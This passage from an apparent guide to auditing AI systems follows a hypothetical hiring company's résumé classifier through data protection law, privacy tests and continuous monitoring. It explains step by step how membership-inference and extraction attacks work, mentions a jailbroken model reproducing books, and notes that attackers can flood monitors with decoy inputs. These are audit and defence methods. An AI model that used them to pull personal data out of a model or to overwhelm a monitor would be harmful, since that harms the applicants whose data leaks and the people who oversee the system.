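| Sensitive data | PT-7 | How the company finds and handles details of health, religion or union membership |
| Minimisation | SI-12(2) | Which fields entered training, and why |
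| Accuracy | SI-18 | Whether corrections in the archive reached the training set |
| Retention and deletion | SI-12(3), SI-18(4) | Whether expired or deleted applications remain in any copy |

The purpose for which data was collected is often the weak point in privacy compliance. People send a résumé to get a job, and a privacy notice from 2021 may mention only "handling your application". If so, the company has to show that training a scoring model is compatible with that purpose, or leave those applications out of the training data. PT-3(1) would help, because a tag on each application could record its permitted uses, and the training code could skip any application not tagged for training.

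Consent is rarely a safe legal basis in recruitment, because applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances. The company will probably rely on legitimate interest instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, lists the three conditions in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override it. An auditor can test necessity by asking whether 20,000 applications would have produced an equally good classifier. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines suggest looking for "dataset consent tracking", but a company that relies on legitimate interest has no consents to track, so its auditor should look at how it handles objections.

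The rules on legal basis may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new GDPR article would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI models on the basis of legitimate interest. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so an auditor should apply the current law for now.

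Résumés often contain sensitive details, such as a post in a trade union or an illness that explains a gap in employment, so these details need separate attention. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) repeats a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on data sets that an organisation collects as a whole and cannot separate. If such a set contains even one sensitive item, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, unless an exception applies. A company that never looked for sensitive items can't show that it separated them.

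SI-12(2) requires organisations to minimise personal information in testing, training and research, and leaves a blank for the techniques. The wording fits model training, though NIST may well have had staff training in mind. The company could write "remove names, photographs, street addresses and dates of birth". An auditor can then check whether those fields are gone and whether the remaining ones are needed. If the classifier is just as accurate without applicants' hobbies, the company has little reason to train on them.

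To check retention, the auditor can pick 40 applications that should have expired and search for them in the archive, the training set, the backups and the engineers' working copies. The auditor is most likely to find them in the working copies. Logs of the live system also hold personal data and need their own retention limit.

### When a model counts as personal data

Data protection law may still apply to the company's classifier after training ends, even though the classifier contains only numbers. According to the EDPB's Opinion, information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so whether a model is anonymous depends on the case. A model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that mimics a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

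For other models, the EDPB sets a two-part test. The likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

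Direct access matters for the hiring classifier because an engineer could copy the model file or a thief could steal it. Queries are almost useless to applicants, who see only an invitation or a rejection. Regulators may accept less testing for an internal model than for one on the open internet, but the company still has to consider what someone with the file could do.

The Opinion also lists documents that regulators should look for, including the threat model, test reports showing who tested what and when, and advice from the data protection officer. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. An auditor can use the list almost unchanged as a request for evidence.

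#### Later guidance

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) build on that judgment. They are still a draft, and comments closed on 30 October. A consultant who receives a copy of the classifier and has no realistic way to identify anyone from it might hold anonymous data. But if the consultant is reasonably likely to pass the copy to somebody who may be able to identify people, the data count as personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the consultant too. A contract that forbids re-identification helps but does not count as a legal prohibition.

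The draft also describes a test for whether an inference comes from a particular person's data. The EDPB suggests producing the output twice, once with the person's record and once without it. If the inference works equally well both times, it reflects the general population. For example, the classifier may predict that people with a certain career do well at interview, which would hold even for someone who never applied. The prediction would leak a person's data only if it depended on that person's own application.

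An attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large data set, provided the attacker knows which result to trust. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker infers everyone's salary, gets one right and cannot tell which, so the EDPB does not count the attack as effective. Learning that someone is in a data set can also reveal something about them. The draft's example is a member of a rowing club, but learning that someone applied to a competitor of their current employer could do more damage.

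White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. If that position prevails, these tests will remain relevant.

#### When attack tests are necessary

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turns the Opinion into a working method. Its signs that a model may have memorised personal data include precise identifying data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, and training without formal privacy protection. A model without these signs may still need testing.

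The hiring classifier probably shows several of them. Some people apply every year with nearly the same résumé, and some records are rare, such as that of an applicant who was both a deep-sea diver and a tax lawyer. The CNIL recommends trying the easiest attacks first, which saves money if one succeeds. It is also working with other French bodies on PANAME, a project to build a shared software library for such tests.

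### How a membership inference attack works

Membership inference works because models often fit their training examples a little more closely than other examples, so a model's high confidence is evidence that a record was in the training data. But it is weak evidence on its own, because some records are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them.

The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), corrects for this by working out what is normal for each record:

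1. The tester takes a pool of similar applications and trains perhaps 128 "shadow" models, each on a random half of the pool. About 64 of them have seen any given application and 64 have not.
2. For one application, the tester records the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the true outcome, and converts it to φ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 1.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the values from models that saw the application, and another to the values from models that did not.
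4. The tester runs the application through the real classifier, calculates φ, and divides the height of the "seen" curve at that point by the height of the "unseen" curve.
5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attack flags the application as a member.

Suppose the real classifier gives the diver's true outcome a probability of 94%, so φ is about 2.8. φ averages 3.0 across models trained on the diver's application and 1.0 across models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is about 600, which is strong evidence of membership. A conventional accountant may also have a φ of 2.8, but with averages of 2.1 and 2.0. The ratio is then about 1.3, so the same confidence is almost no evidence of membership.

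The hiring company's auditor can run this attack in full because the company has the training code, the data and the weights. An outsider would need the text of the application, similar applications and access to scores. The auditor's greater access makes the attack a demanding test, which is appropriate if a former engineer might have a copy of the model.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 1,000 applications that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not:

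| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 400 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 52% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 98% |

Attack B exposes 50 people almost with certainty, while attack A leaves doubt about everyone, even though attack A has the higher average accuracy and attack B's is barely better than guessing. The gap widens if members are rare. If an outsider tests 10,000 people in the industry, of whom 500 once applied, about 7% of attack A's flags would be correct, compared with about 72% of attack B's.

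The useful measure is therefore the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack flags) at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This also fits the legal test better than an average, because the EDPB requires the likelihood of leakage to be insignificant for every person and asks whether an attacker can tell which results to trust.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many records. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means one false positive, and the 95% confidence interval reaches nearly 0.6%. The company should hold back at least 10,000 applications from training for this test.

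### Flawed comparison sets

A membership test needs records that were not in the training data, and researchers who study other people's language models rarely have good ones. They have often used text published before the model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members, but the two groups then differ in more than membership. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr separated the groups using clues such as dates and vocabulary, without consulting the model. Their method did better than published attacks on common test sets, so results from such sets provide very little evidence about leakage.

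The hiring company could easily repeat the mistake. If it compares its 50,000 training applications with this year's, an attack may only be detecting which résumés mention newer software. The company can avoid this by setting aside a random group of applications for comparison before training. The auditor can then ask someone to guess, from the text alone, which group each application belongs to. If they do much better than chance, the comparison set is flawed.

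*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the objection to individual accusations. To show convincingly that a model was trained on a record, an accuser must know how often the test would flag that record for models that weren't trained on it, and people outside the developer usually can't train those models. The argument doesn't affect tests that use randomly chosen canaries (artificial records planted in the training data), because chance alone decides which canaries the model is trained on.

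### What recent tests of language models found

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues avoided the comparison problem by training their own models. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack on models of up to one billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many decisions about individual records depended so much on the randomness of training that they were no better than a coin toss.

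This is mildly reassuring about text that a large model saw once among billions of words, but it doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where a model may see a small set of personal records several times. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda and colleagues planted canaries in a small model's fine-tuning data, and their attack detected 49.6% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

#### Extraction tests

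An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce its training text. The tester gives the model the start of a training document and compares the model's continuation with the original. A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation because it is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Making only one attempt per document can badly underestimate the risk. If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a document a probability of 90%, it will reproduce all 50 in about 0.5% of attempts. A single attempt would almost certainly miss this, but 1,000 attempts would have about a 99% chance of reproducing the text at least once. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate these chances directly.

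*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced some entire books almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4% of it. These models date from 2025. Famous books appear in many copies online, so a résumé that occurs once is much less likely to be extracted, although one that its owner posted on a dozen job sites may be at greater risk.

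The hiring classifier outputs only scores, so it cannot reproduce a résumé. The company would need an extraction test if it fine-tuned the assistant on old applications. According to NIST's draft text for SC-7(10), a control on preventing exfiltration, an attacker who already knows more can extract more. The tester should therefore start with real details, such as an applicant's name and first employer, and try to obtain the phone number. The tester should also run the same prompts about people outside the training data for comparison, since a model can guess some details correctly.

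The tester must also find out where disclosed information came from. If the assistant reveals a phone number because it opened the applicant's file, the company should correct the assistant's permissions, since retraining the model would not help.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the limit on one record's influence, has an exact definition. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for every two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and every set *S* of possible results:

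Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ allows for a small failure of the limit and should be tiny. Since a membership attack only processes the trained model, the same limit applies to its results. If δ is negligible, any attack's true-positive rate can be at most *e*^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 2, *e*^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with 1% false positives can detect at most about 7.4% of members.

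Developers usually achieve this by changing the training process. At each training step, they cap each record's influence and add random noise, and they separately calculate the total privacy loss over all the steps. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for unusual records, because it easily masks their influence.

SI-19(6), the SP 800-53 enhancement on differential privacy, requires an organisation to add random noise to the results of mathematical operations before reporting them. It doesn't require the organisation to specify ε, so a company could claim to meet it by adding a trivial amount of noise. The hiring company should therefore write ε, δ and the type of record into its security plan. An auditor should ask for both SI-19(6) and SI-19(8), in which someone acts as a motivated intruder and tries to re-identify people. NIST's draft outline proposes SI-19(6) but not SI-19(8).

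NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) explain what else to check. One of the most important things is the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as "one record". If the hiring company protects each application at ε = 2, somebody who applied four times is protected only at ε = 8, because the losses add up. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model from 2025, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose details appear in many sequences has a weaker guarantee.

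The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the company did outside the protected procedure. If engineers chose the classifier's vocabulary by looking at the raw applications, or trained 30 versions and kept the best, the privacy calculation has to include those steps. Poor access control can also make the guarantee irrelevant, because anyone who can open the archive can read the applications without attacking the model.

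A valid ε does not by itself make a model legally anonymous. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures regulators should look for, but no single measure is decisive. At ε = 2, an attacker who is initially 50% certain that someone's data was in the training set could, in the worst case, become 88% certain. A regulator might reasonably doubt that this risk is insignificant.

### Auditing the claim with canaries

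Coding errors can break a differential privacy guarantee even if the mathematics is right. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues tested an open-source implementation and showed with near certainty that it did not provide the protection its developers claimed.

Suppose the hiring company claims ε = 2 with a negligible δ. The auditor writes 2,000 fictitious applications to serve as canaries, each with an unusual combination of details, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it enters training. 1,000 happen to go in. The company trains the classifier with its normal code. A tester who doesn't know the results of the tosses then attacks the classifier, using a threshold fixed beforehand. The attack flags 200 of the 1,000 included canaries and 10 of the 1,000 excluded ones.

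The true-positive rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 1%, a ratio of 20. Under the company's claim, the ratio could be at most 7.4. The estimate of ε from these rates is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0.

Chance might explain part of the difference, so the auditor needs a cautious estimate. The lower 95% confidence limit for the true-positive rate is 17.6%, and the upper limit for the false-positive rate is 1.83%. These limits give a lower bound on ε of ln(0.176/0.0183), or about 2.26. This exceeds 2, so the result refutes the claim if the trials are independent.

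#### Using a single training run

Strictly independent trials would each need a new training run, 2,000 in total, because canaries that share a run can influence each other. For example, if 50 of them mention the same invented university, the model may learn the name and the attack may flag all 50 together, which would make the confidence limits too narrow.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) avoids this problem by relying on the coin tosses, which are independent even if the canaries' effects on the model are not. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently right with probability *e*²/(1 + *e*²), or 88.1%.

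The attack guessed "included" 210 times and was right 200 times (95.2%). If every guess had an 88.1% chance of being right, 200 or more correct guesses would occur about three times in 10,000. The claim of ε = 2 therefore fails, and this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that the canaries act separately. The lower bound by this method is roughly 2.4.

The auditor should report the failure as a fault in the privacy guarantee and not say that 20% of applicants are exposed. The canaries were deliberately unusual because differential privacy is meant to protect even the most unusual record. The model may leak much less about typical applicants. The company should then look for the bug, fix it and repeat the test with new canaries.

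The planted applications also affect the classifier, so a company that doesn't want them in its live version can train a separate copy for the audit. The result then applies to the training procedure rather than to the live classifier, so the auditor has to confirm that the live classifier was trained with the same code and settings.

### Why a failed attack proves no privacy

If the attack had flagged 12 included canaries and 10 excluded ones, the lower bound on ε would have been zero. The real ε could still be 1 or 50, because an attack can only give a lower bound. If the company reported this result as "no leakage found" and implied that ε is small, it would have no evidence for that claim.

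The study by Panda and colleagues shows that the result of a privacy audit can depend heavily on the tester's choice of canary. On the same model design, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 49.6% of their canaries but only 4.2% of an earlier kind. An auditor who had used the earlier kind would have reported that the model was fairly private. In another of their tests, the training procedure had a mathematical guarantee of ε = 4, but the attack established a lower bound of only about 1, so the actual privacy loss could have been anywhere between the two.

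The number of canaries also limits the test. With the separate confidence limits, even an attack that flagged all 1,000 included canaries and none of the excluded ones would give a lower bound on ε of about 5.6, so the test could not refute a claim of ε = 8 however much the model leaked.

The EDPB draws the same conclusion in legal terms, warning that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. An upper limit on leakage requires a proof and code that implements it correctly. The auditor should therefore read the privacy calculation and the training code, and use attacks to look for mistakes in them.

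### Can anyone verify a deletion?

If a rejected applicant asks the company to delete her data, an auditor can trace the request through the archive, the training set and the backups, much as with any other database. It is harder to audit the classifier that was already trained on her application.

The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) separates requests about the training data from requests about the model. If the model is not anonymous, people's rights apply to it too. But training spreads each record's influence across many parameters, and the CNIL says companies generally can't find everything a model has memorised about one person. It recommends telling people when deleting their data from the training set won't immediately change the model.

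However, some models, including support vector machines, store certain training records in their parameters, so the company can find and remove them. It can also find and remove records in a document index that the assistant searches. An auditor should ask what kind of model the classifier is before accepting that deletion is impossible.

A membership test cannot settle whether a particular deletion worked. If it flags the woman's application after the deletion, this may be a false alarm, and if it doesn't, the attack may be too weak. The coin-toss decisions that Hayes and colleagues found matter most here, because the question is about one person. The model's parameters cannot settle it either. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi and colleagues showed that training with and without a given record can produce practically the same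 model, and concluded that proof of deletion has to come from the process that produced the model.

For the hiring company, the most convincing process is to retrain without the deleted records:

1. The auditor selects 25 deletion requests at random and confirms that the applications are gone from the training set and every working copy.
2. The company records a checksum of the reduced training set and trains a new classifier from scratch. Continuing from the old model would carry over what it had learned.
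3. The auditor confirms that the live system uses the new version, and that the company has deleted the old ones or can justify keeping them.

Canaries can test the whole deletion process. The company plants 1,000 canaries in the training data, requests the deletion of a random half, and retrains. If the deletion worked, an attack should flag the deleted canaries no more often than canaries that were never in the data. If it flags 150 of 500 deleted canaries but only 5 of 500 unused ones, some copy of the deleted data has survived.

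The CNIL accepts that retraining can be disproportionately expensive, and weighs the cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm to the person. The expense may excuse the supplier of a large language model from retraining, but it is a weak argument for a classifier that the hiring company already retrains several times a year, since the company can leave the deleted applications out the next time.

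Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust an existing model to remove a record's influence. An auditor should ask for a comparison with a model that the company retrained from scratch. Output filters take even less work, and may be the only practical way to stop a language model from repeating a false accusation about someone. But a filter leaves the information in the model, and anyone who obtains the model file can run it without the filter.

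## Auditing continuous monitoring

The robustness and privacy tests show how the hiring system behaved on the day they were run. Applicants, attack methods and the supplier's model keep changing afterwards. The company therefore needs continuous monitoring, which means checking repeatedly after deployment that its controls still work and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor has to find out whether the monitoring would detect a problem and whether anyone would then act on it.

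### What the NIST controls require

CA-7, the SP 800-53 control on continuous monitoring, requires an organisation to write a monitoring strategy for each system. The organisation chooses metrics, decides how often to monitor them and how often to reassess its controls, analyses the results, responds to them and reports to named people. The control leaves the organisation to set the metrics, frequencies and recipients, so it can comply by monitoring only its servers.

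SI-4, on system monitoring, covers attacks and unauthorised use. It requires the organisation to define what it wants to detect, analyse unusual events, and adjust its monitoring when the risk changes. The organisation must also obtain a legal opinion on the monitoring, which matters when the logs contain job applications.

NIST's 2011 guide to running a continuous monitoring programme, SP 800-137, has six steps: define a strategy, establish the programme, implement it, analyse and report the findings, respond to them, and review the programme. "Continuous" here means often enough to support risk decisions, so a yearly check can be enough for a control that rarely changes. NIST wrote the guide with servers and networks in mind, but its steps still work for a model with suitable metrics.

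DoD's tailoring guide adapts these controls to AI, but its monitoring table assigns CA-7(3), the trend analysis enhancement, to the infrastructure and not to models. This is odd because drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, is a trend. The hiring company should still apply CA-7(3) to its classifier.

### Controls, performance and attacks

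Monitoring can have three different objects, and a company that does one of them well may neglect the others.

| What the company monitors | Main controls | Example from the hiring system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | CA-7 | A weekly check that the live model file matches the approved checksum | An approved model whose scores have become unreliable |
| Model performance | MDS-10, LOG-16 | The monthly share of applicants in each score band | 200 manipulated résumés among 200,000 |
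| Attacks | SI-4, LOG-15 | Alerts for hidden text or for many near-identical résumés | A change in the applicants that involves no attacker |

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, divide the subject more finely. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories:

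- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- Human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and useful to them.
- Security: where attackers could exploit or misuse it.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and controls.
- Large-scale impacts: what it does to people and society more widely.

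The hiring company would probably think of the first, second and fourth of these without being prompted, but human factors are easier to forget. If recruiters stop reading résumés because the assistant's summaries are usually right, the system has changed even though every technical metric is the same.

The most basic gap that Rao and colleagues report is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly. Other problems included detecting drift, a lack of data with known correct answers, logs scattered across many machines, poor sharing of incident information, and the cost of qualified staff. One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur.

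The report records expert opinion and doesn't test any monitoring method. The number of comments on a topic partly reflects who attended. The report also concentrates on generative AI, so it applies better to the assistant than to the classifier. NIST's *New Report*, a summary page, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. One workable answer is for the hiring company's own staff to do the monitoring and for the auditor to test whether they do it properly.

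### FedRAMP's move to automated validation

FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, is automating much of the monitoring of controls. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, its new Consolidated Rules took effect on 4 July 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. Providers can currently follow either the older route, Rev5, which uses SP 800-53 baselines, or the newer one, 20x, which uses Key Security Indicators. These indicators are short statements of security outcomes that a provider has to keep validating. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider persistently reviews whether its change management procedures are effective.

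FedRAMP announced in June in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was no longer a pilot. It will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

The programme has also largely replaced the term "continuous monitoring" with "Ongoing Certification". FedRAMP explains that most people involved had come to treat the old term as another name for vulnerability scans. A company that tells an auditor it has continuous monitoring may therefore mean only that it scans its servers every month.

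During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to validate the indicators at least every seven days for machine-based resources and every three months for everything else. The current rules may set different intervals. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also requires 20x providers in Class B, one of four certification classes, to have all their indicators independently assessed at least once a year.

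FedRAMP notes that many automated services don't need representative sampling, because software can check most of their security measures continuously. The assessor no longer has to draw 25 changes and look for 25 reports, but does have to examine the software that checks every change. In an earlier draft of the validation rules, FedRAMP told assessors to evaluate the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of these processes, and how much of the service they covered. A script can keep reporting "pass" for months after losing its connection to the server.

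The new rules are less useful for auditing learned behaviour. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers to report to customers every three months on changes, incidents, accepted vulnerabilities and similar matters, but the required contents don't include a model's accuracy or drift. FedRAMP has also removed most of the values it used to prescribe for the blanks in SP 800-53, and now expects providers to set their own. Auditors should therefore check whether older FedRAMP requirements, such as the one on validating all inputs under SI-10, still apply.

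### What the AICM adds

The AI Controls Matrix deals with the model more directly. For MDS-10, the control on performance monitoring, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the provider has chosen metrics that suit the model and its use, set a baseline and an acceptable threshold for each, connected the metrics to alerts, and investigated any decline in performance.

LOG-15 and LOG-16 require the provider to log and monitor the content and metadata of all model inputs and outputs. Auditors check that each record shows the time, the model version and the source of the request, and that output records include a confidence score.

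LOG-14, which is easy to overlook, covers failures of the monitoring system itself and requires immediate notice to the person responsible. If the feed of scores stops, a badly designed dashboard may keep showing last week's healthy figures.

### Measuring drift

The company can measure a change in the classifier's scores without knowing whether any score is right. A common measure, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). If *bᵢ* is the share of applicants in score band *i* during a baseline period and *aᵢ* is the share now, then:

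PSI = Σᵢ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) · ln(*aᵢ*/*bᵢ*)

By custom, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one. Suppose the hiring company's scores shift like this:

| Score band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The PSI is 0.063, too low to trigger the customary alarm. But if the score cut-off stays fixed at the bottom of the high band, invitations rise from 40,000 to 60,000 a year. If the company instead raises the cut-off so that it still invites 20% of applicants, 20,000 people a year miss out on an interview even though their scores would have earned them one before.

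The customary PSI limits don't account for how the scores are used or for sample size. If the high band grows from 20% to 21% and the low band shrinks to 49%, the PSI is 0.0007, yet the company would send 2,000 more invitations at a fixed cut-off. A PSI of 0.063 is far too large to be chance among 200,000 applicants, but among 100 applicants for a specialist job, chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 4% of the time. The company should base its alarm on how many applicants are affected, for example by triggering it when the share above the cut-off changes by one percentage point, and use PSI as a supplement.

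The choice of baseline also affects what the PSI detects. If the high band grows by one point a month for ten months and the company compares each month with the one before, the PSI never reaches 0.001. A comparison with a fixed baseline would show the full ten-point change.

PSI doesn't show the cause of a shift either. The applicants may be better qualified, they may have learned what the classifier scores highly, or an update may have changed how the software extracts text. PSI can also miss a serious fault. If the classifier wrongly swapped 10,000 people in the high band with 10,000 in the low band, the PSI would be zero.

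#### Late and missing labels

To find that last kind of fault, the company needs labels, which are correct answers to compare with the scores. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that labels for deployed systems are often late, expensive or unavailable. The hiring company has all three problems. Interview results take weeks, and evidence of how well someone does the job may take a year. The company usually gets no result for the 160,000 rejected applicants.

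The missing labels are the more serious problem because they are not missing at random. If 70% of invited applicants do well at interview every month, the classifier looks stable. But it could have begun to reject good candidates from a new kind of training course, and the interview results would not show this because rejected candidates are not interviewed.

The company can collect some of the missing labels. Two recruiters could read 20 randomly chosen rejected résumés each week, without seeing the scores, and decide whether each applicant deserved an interview. The company could also interview 200 rejected applicants a year, chosen at random. That would use 0.5% of its interview places and give better evidence than reading résumés. Interviewers shouldn't see the scores either, because a high score may influence their judgement, and the label would then partly reflect the classifier's score.

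### Auditing as statistical risk control

With small weekly samples, auditors must judge whether a run of bad results is due to chance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating the whole audit of a deployed system as a problem of this kind. Auditors would express each requirement as a constraint, estimate the risk that the system is violating it, and update the estimate as data arrives. Someone would intervene when the risk passed an agreed limit.

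Ordinary significance tests don't suit continuous monitoring because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repeated test. If the company tests a constraint every week at a 5% false-alarm rate, and nothing is wrong all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Vadlamani and colleagues point to sequential methods that remain valid however often the company checks the results.

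A simple version would work for the recruiters' weekly sample. Suppose the constraint is that no more than 5% of rejected applicants deserved an interview. The company starts with a running total of 1. It multiplies the total by 2 (0.10/0.05) each time the recruiters find a wrongly rejected applicant, and by about 0.947 (0.90/0.95) each time they agree with a rejection. It raises the alarm if the total reaches 20.

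As long as the true share is 5% or less, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the test runs for years. If the share is 10% from the start, the alarm typically comes after roughly 150 résumés, or about two months. A long period with a low share pushes the total close to zero and delays a later alarm, so the company should restart the test from time to time, even though this somewhat raises the chance of a false alarm.

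The proposal depends on somebody turning each requirement into a measurable quantity, and people may disagree about which quantity to use. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer defended it with a different definition of fairness, based on how reliable the scores were within each group. An auditing tool confirmed both claims, each under its own definition.

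One of the paper's methods also needs audit data that are exchangeable with its calibration data, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their statistical properties. Drift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee can fail when the company needs it most. The recruiters' test avoids this problem by sampling from current applicants, but it assumes that the sample is random and that the recruiters are right.

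*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* is a position paper and reports no trial of the complete approach.

### When most alerts are false

Monitoring for attacks raises a different statistical problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the company's 200,000 applications are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
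|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |
| Total | 2,178 | 197,822 | 200,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,178 alerts, or 8%, are real, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as catching 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. To make half the alerts real, the company would need to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.09%.

The detector can still be useful. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 363 hours a year, which is manageable for a large employer. The company can also run the detector only on the 40,000 applicants it is about to invite, since a manipulated résumé that fails does no harm to other applicants. If 120 of the 200 manipulated résumés clear the cut-off, the detector would raise 108 true alerts and about 399 false ones, so 21% of the alerts would be true. Nobody should reject an applicant because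 of an alert alone.

The bigger danger is that reviewers get used to dismissing alerts. An auditor can test this by planting 100 manipulated résumés, labelled so that they cannot displace real applicants. If the detector flags 88 and the reviewers dismiss 30 of those, the company catches only 58 of the 100, regardless of the detection rate in the detector's specification.

Planted records are also the only practical way to measure missed attacks. Someone who read 500 randomly chosen unflagged applications would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 20 that got through.

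DoD warns that attackers may also send inputs designed to raise the cost of monitoring. Somebody who submitted 5,000 odd-looking applications could more than triple the review queue and hide a few serious attempts in it. The auditor should ask what the company does when the queue gets too long. The company should not simply raise the detector's threshold until the backlog disappears.

### An audit procedure for monitoring

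The following procedure tests whether the monitoring works, from the choice of metrics to the decisions people make. An auditor cannot determine this by reading the monitoring policy.

1. Inspect the metrics and thresholds. For each one, the auditor notes the formula, the baseline, the limit, who approved it and when. The change history deserves particular attention. If somebody raised the PSI limit from 0.1 to 0.2 the day after an alert, the auditor should ask why. It also helps to convert each limit into the number of applicants who could be affected before anyone is alerted.
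2. Replay past data. The auditor runs last year's logged scores through the monitoring software and compares the resulting alerts with the company's records. If the replay produces 14 alerts and the company recorded 11, three went missing. Someone may have switched the monitor off for a while, or changed its settings later.
3. Inject a known fault. In an isolated copy of the system, an engineer makes the text extraction drop the second column of every two-column résumé. The auditor measures how long it takes for an alert to reach a person. A separate test stops the feed of scores, to check the notice that LOG-14 requires.
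4. Trace alerts to decisions. The auditor picks ten alerts, including some that staff closed as false, and finds out who looked at each, what they checked, what they decided and whether anything changed. The auditor also works backwards from known problems, such as a complaint that proved correct, to see whether an alert preceded them.
5. Check the retest triggers. The auditor compares the deployment log with the list of changes that should have led to new tests.

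Auditors often learn the most from the fourth step. A company can have excellent dashboards but no agreed response, a gap that the workshop participants described to NIST. If seven of the ten alerts ended with "looks fine, closed" and no evidence, the company is detecting events but doing little monitoring as CA-7 defines it, because CA-7 requires a response to the results. DoD lets authorising officials accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system in some cases, but they have to document and justify the decision.

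### Which changes should trigger a retest

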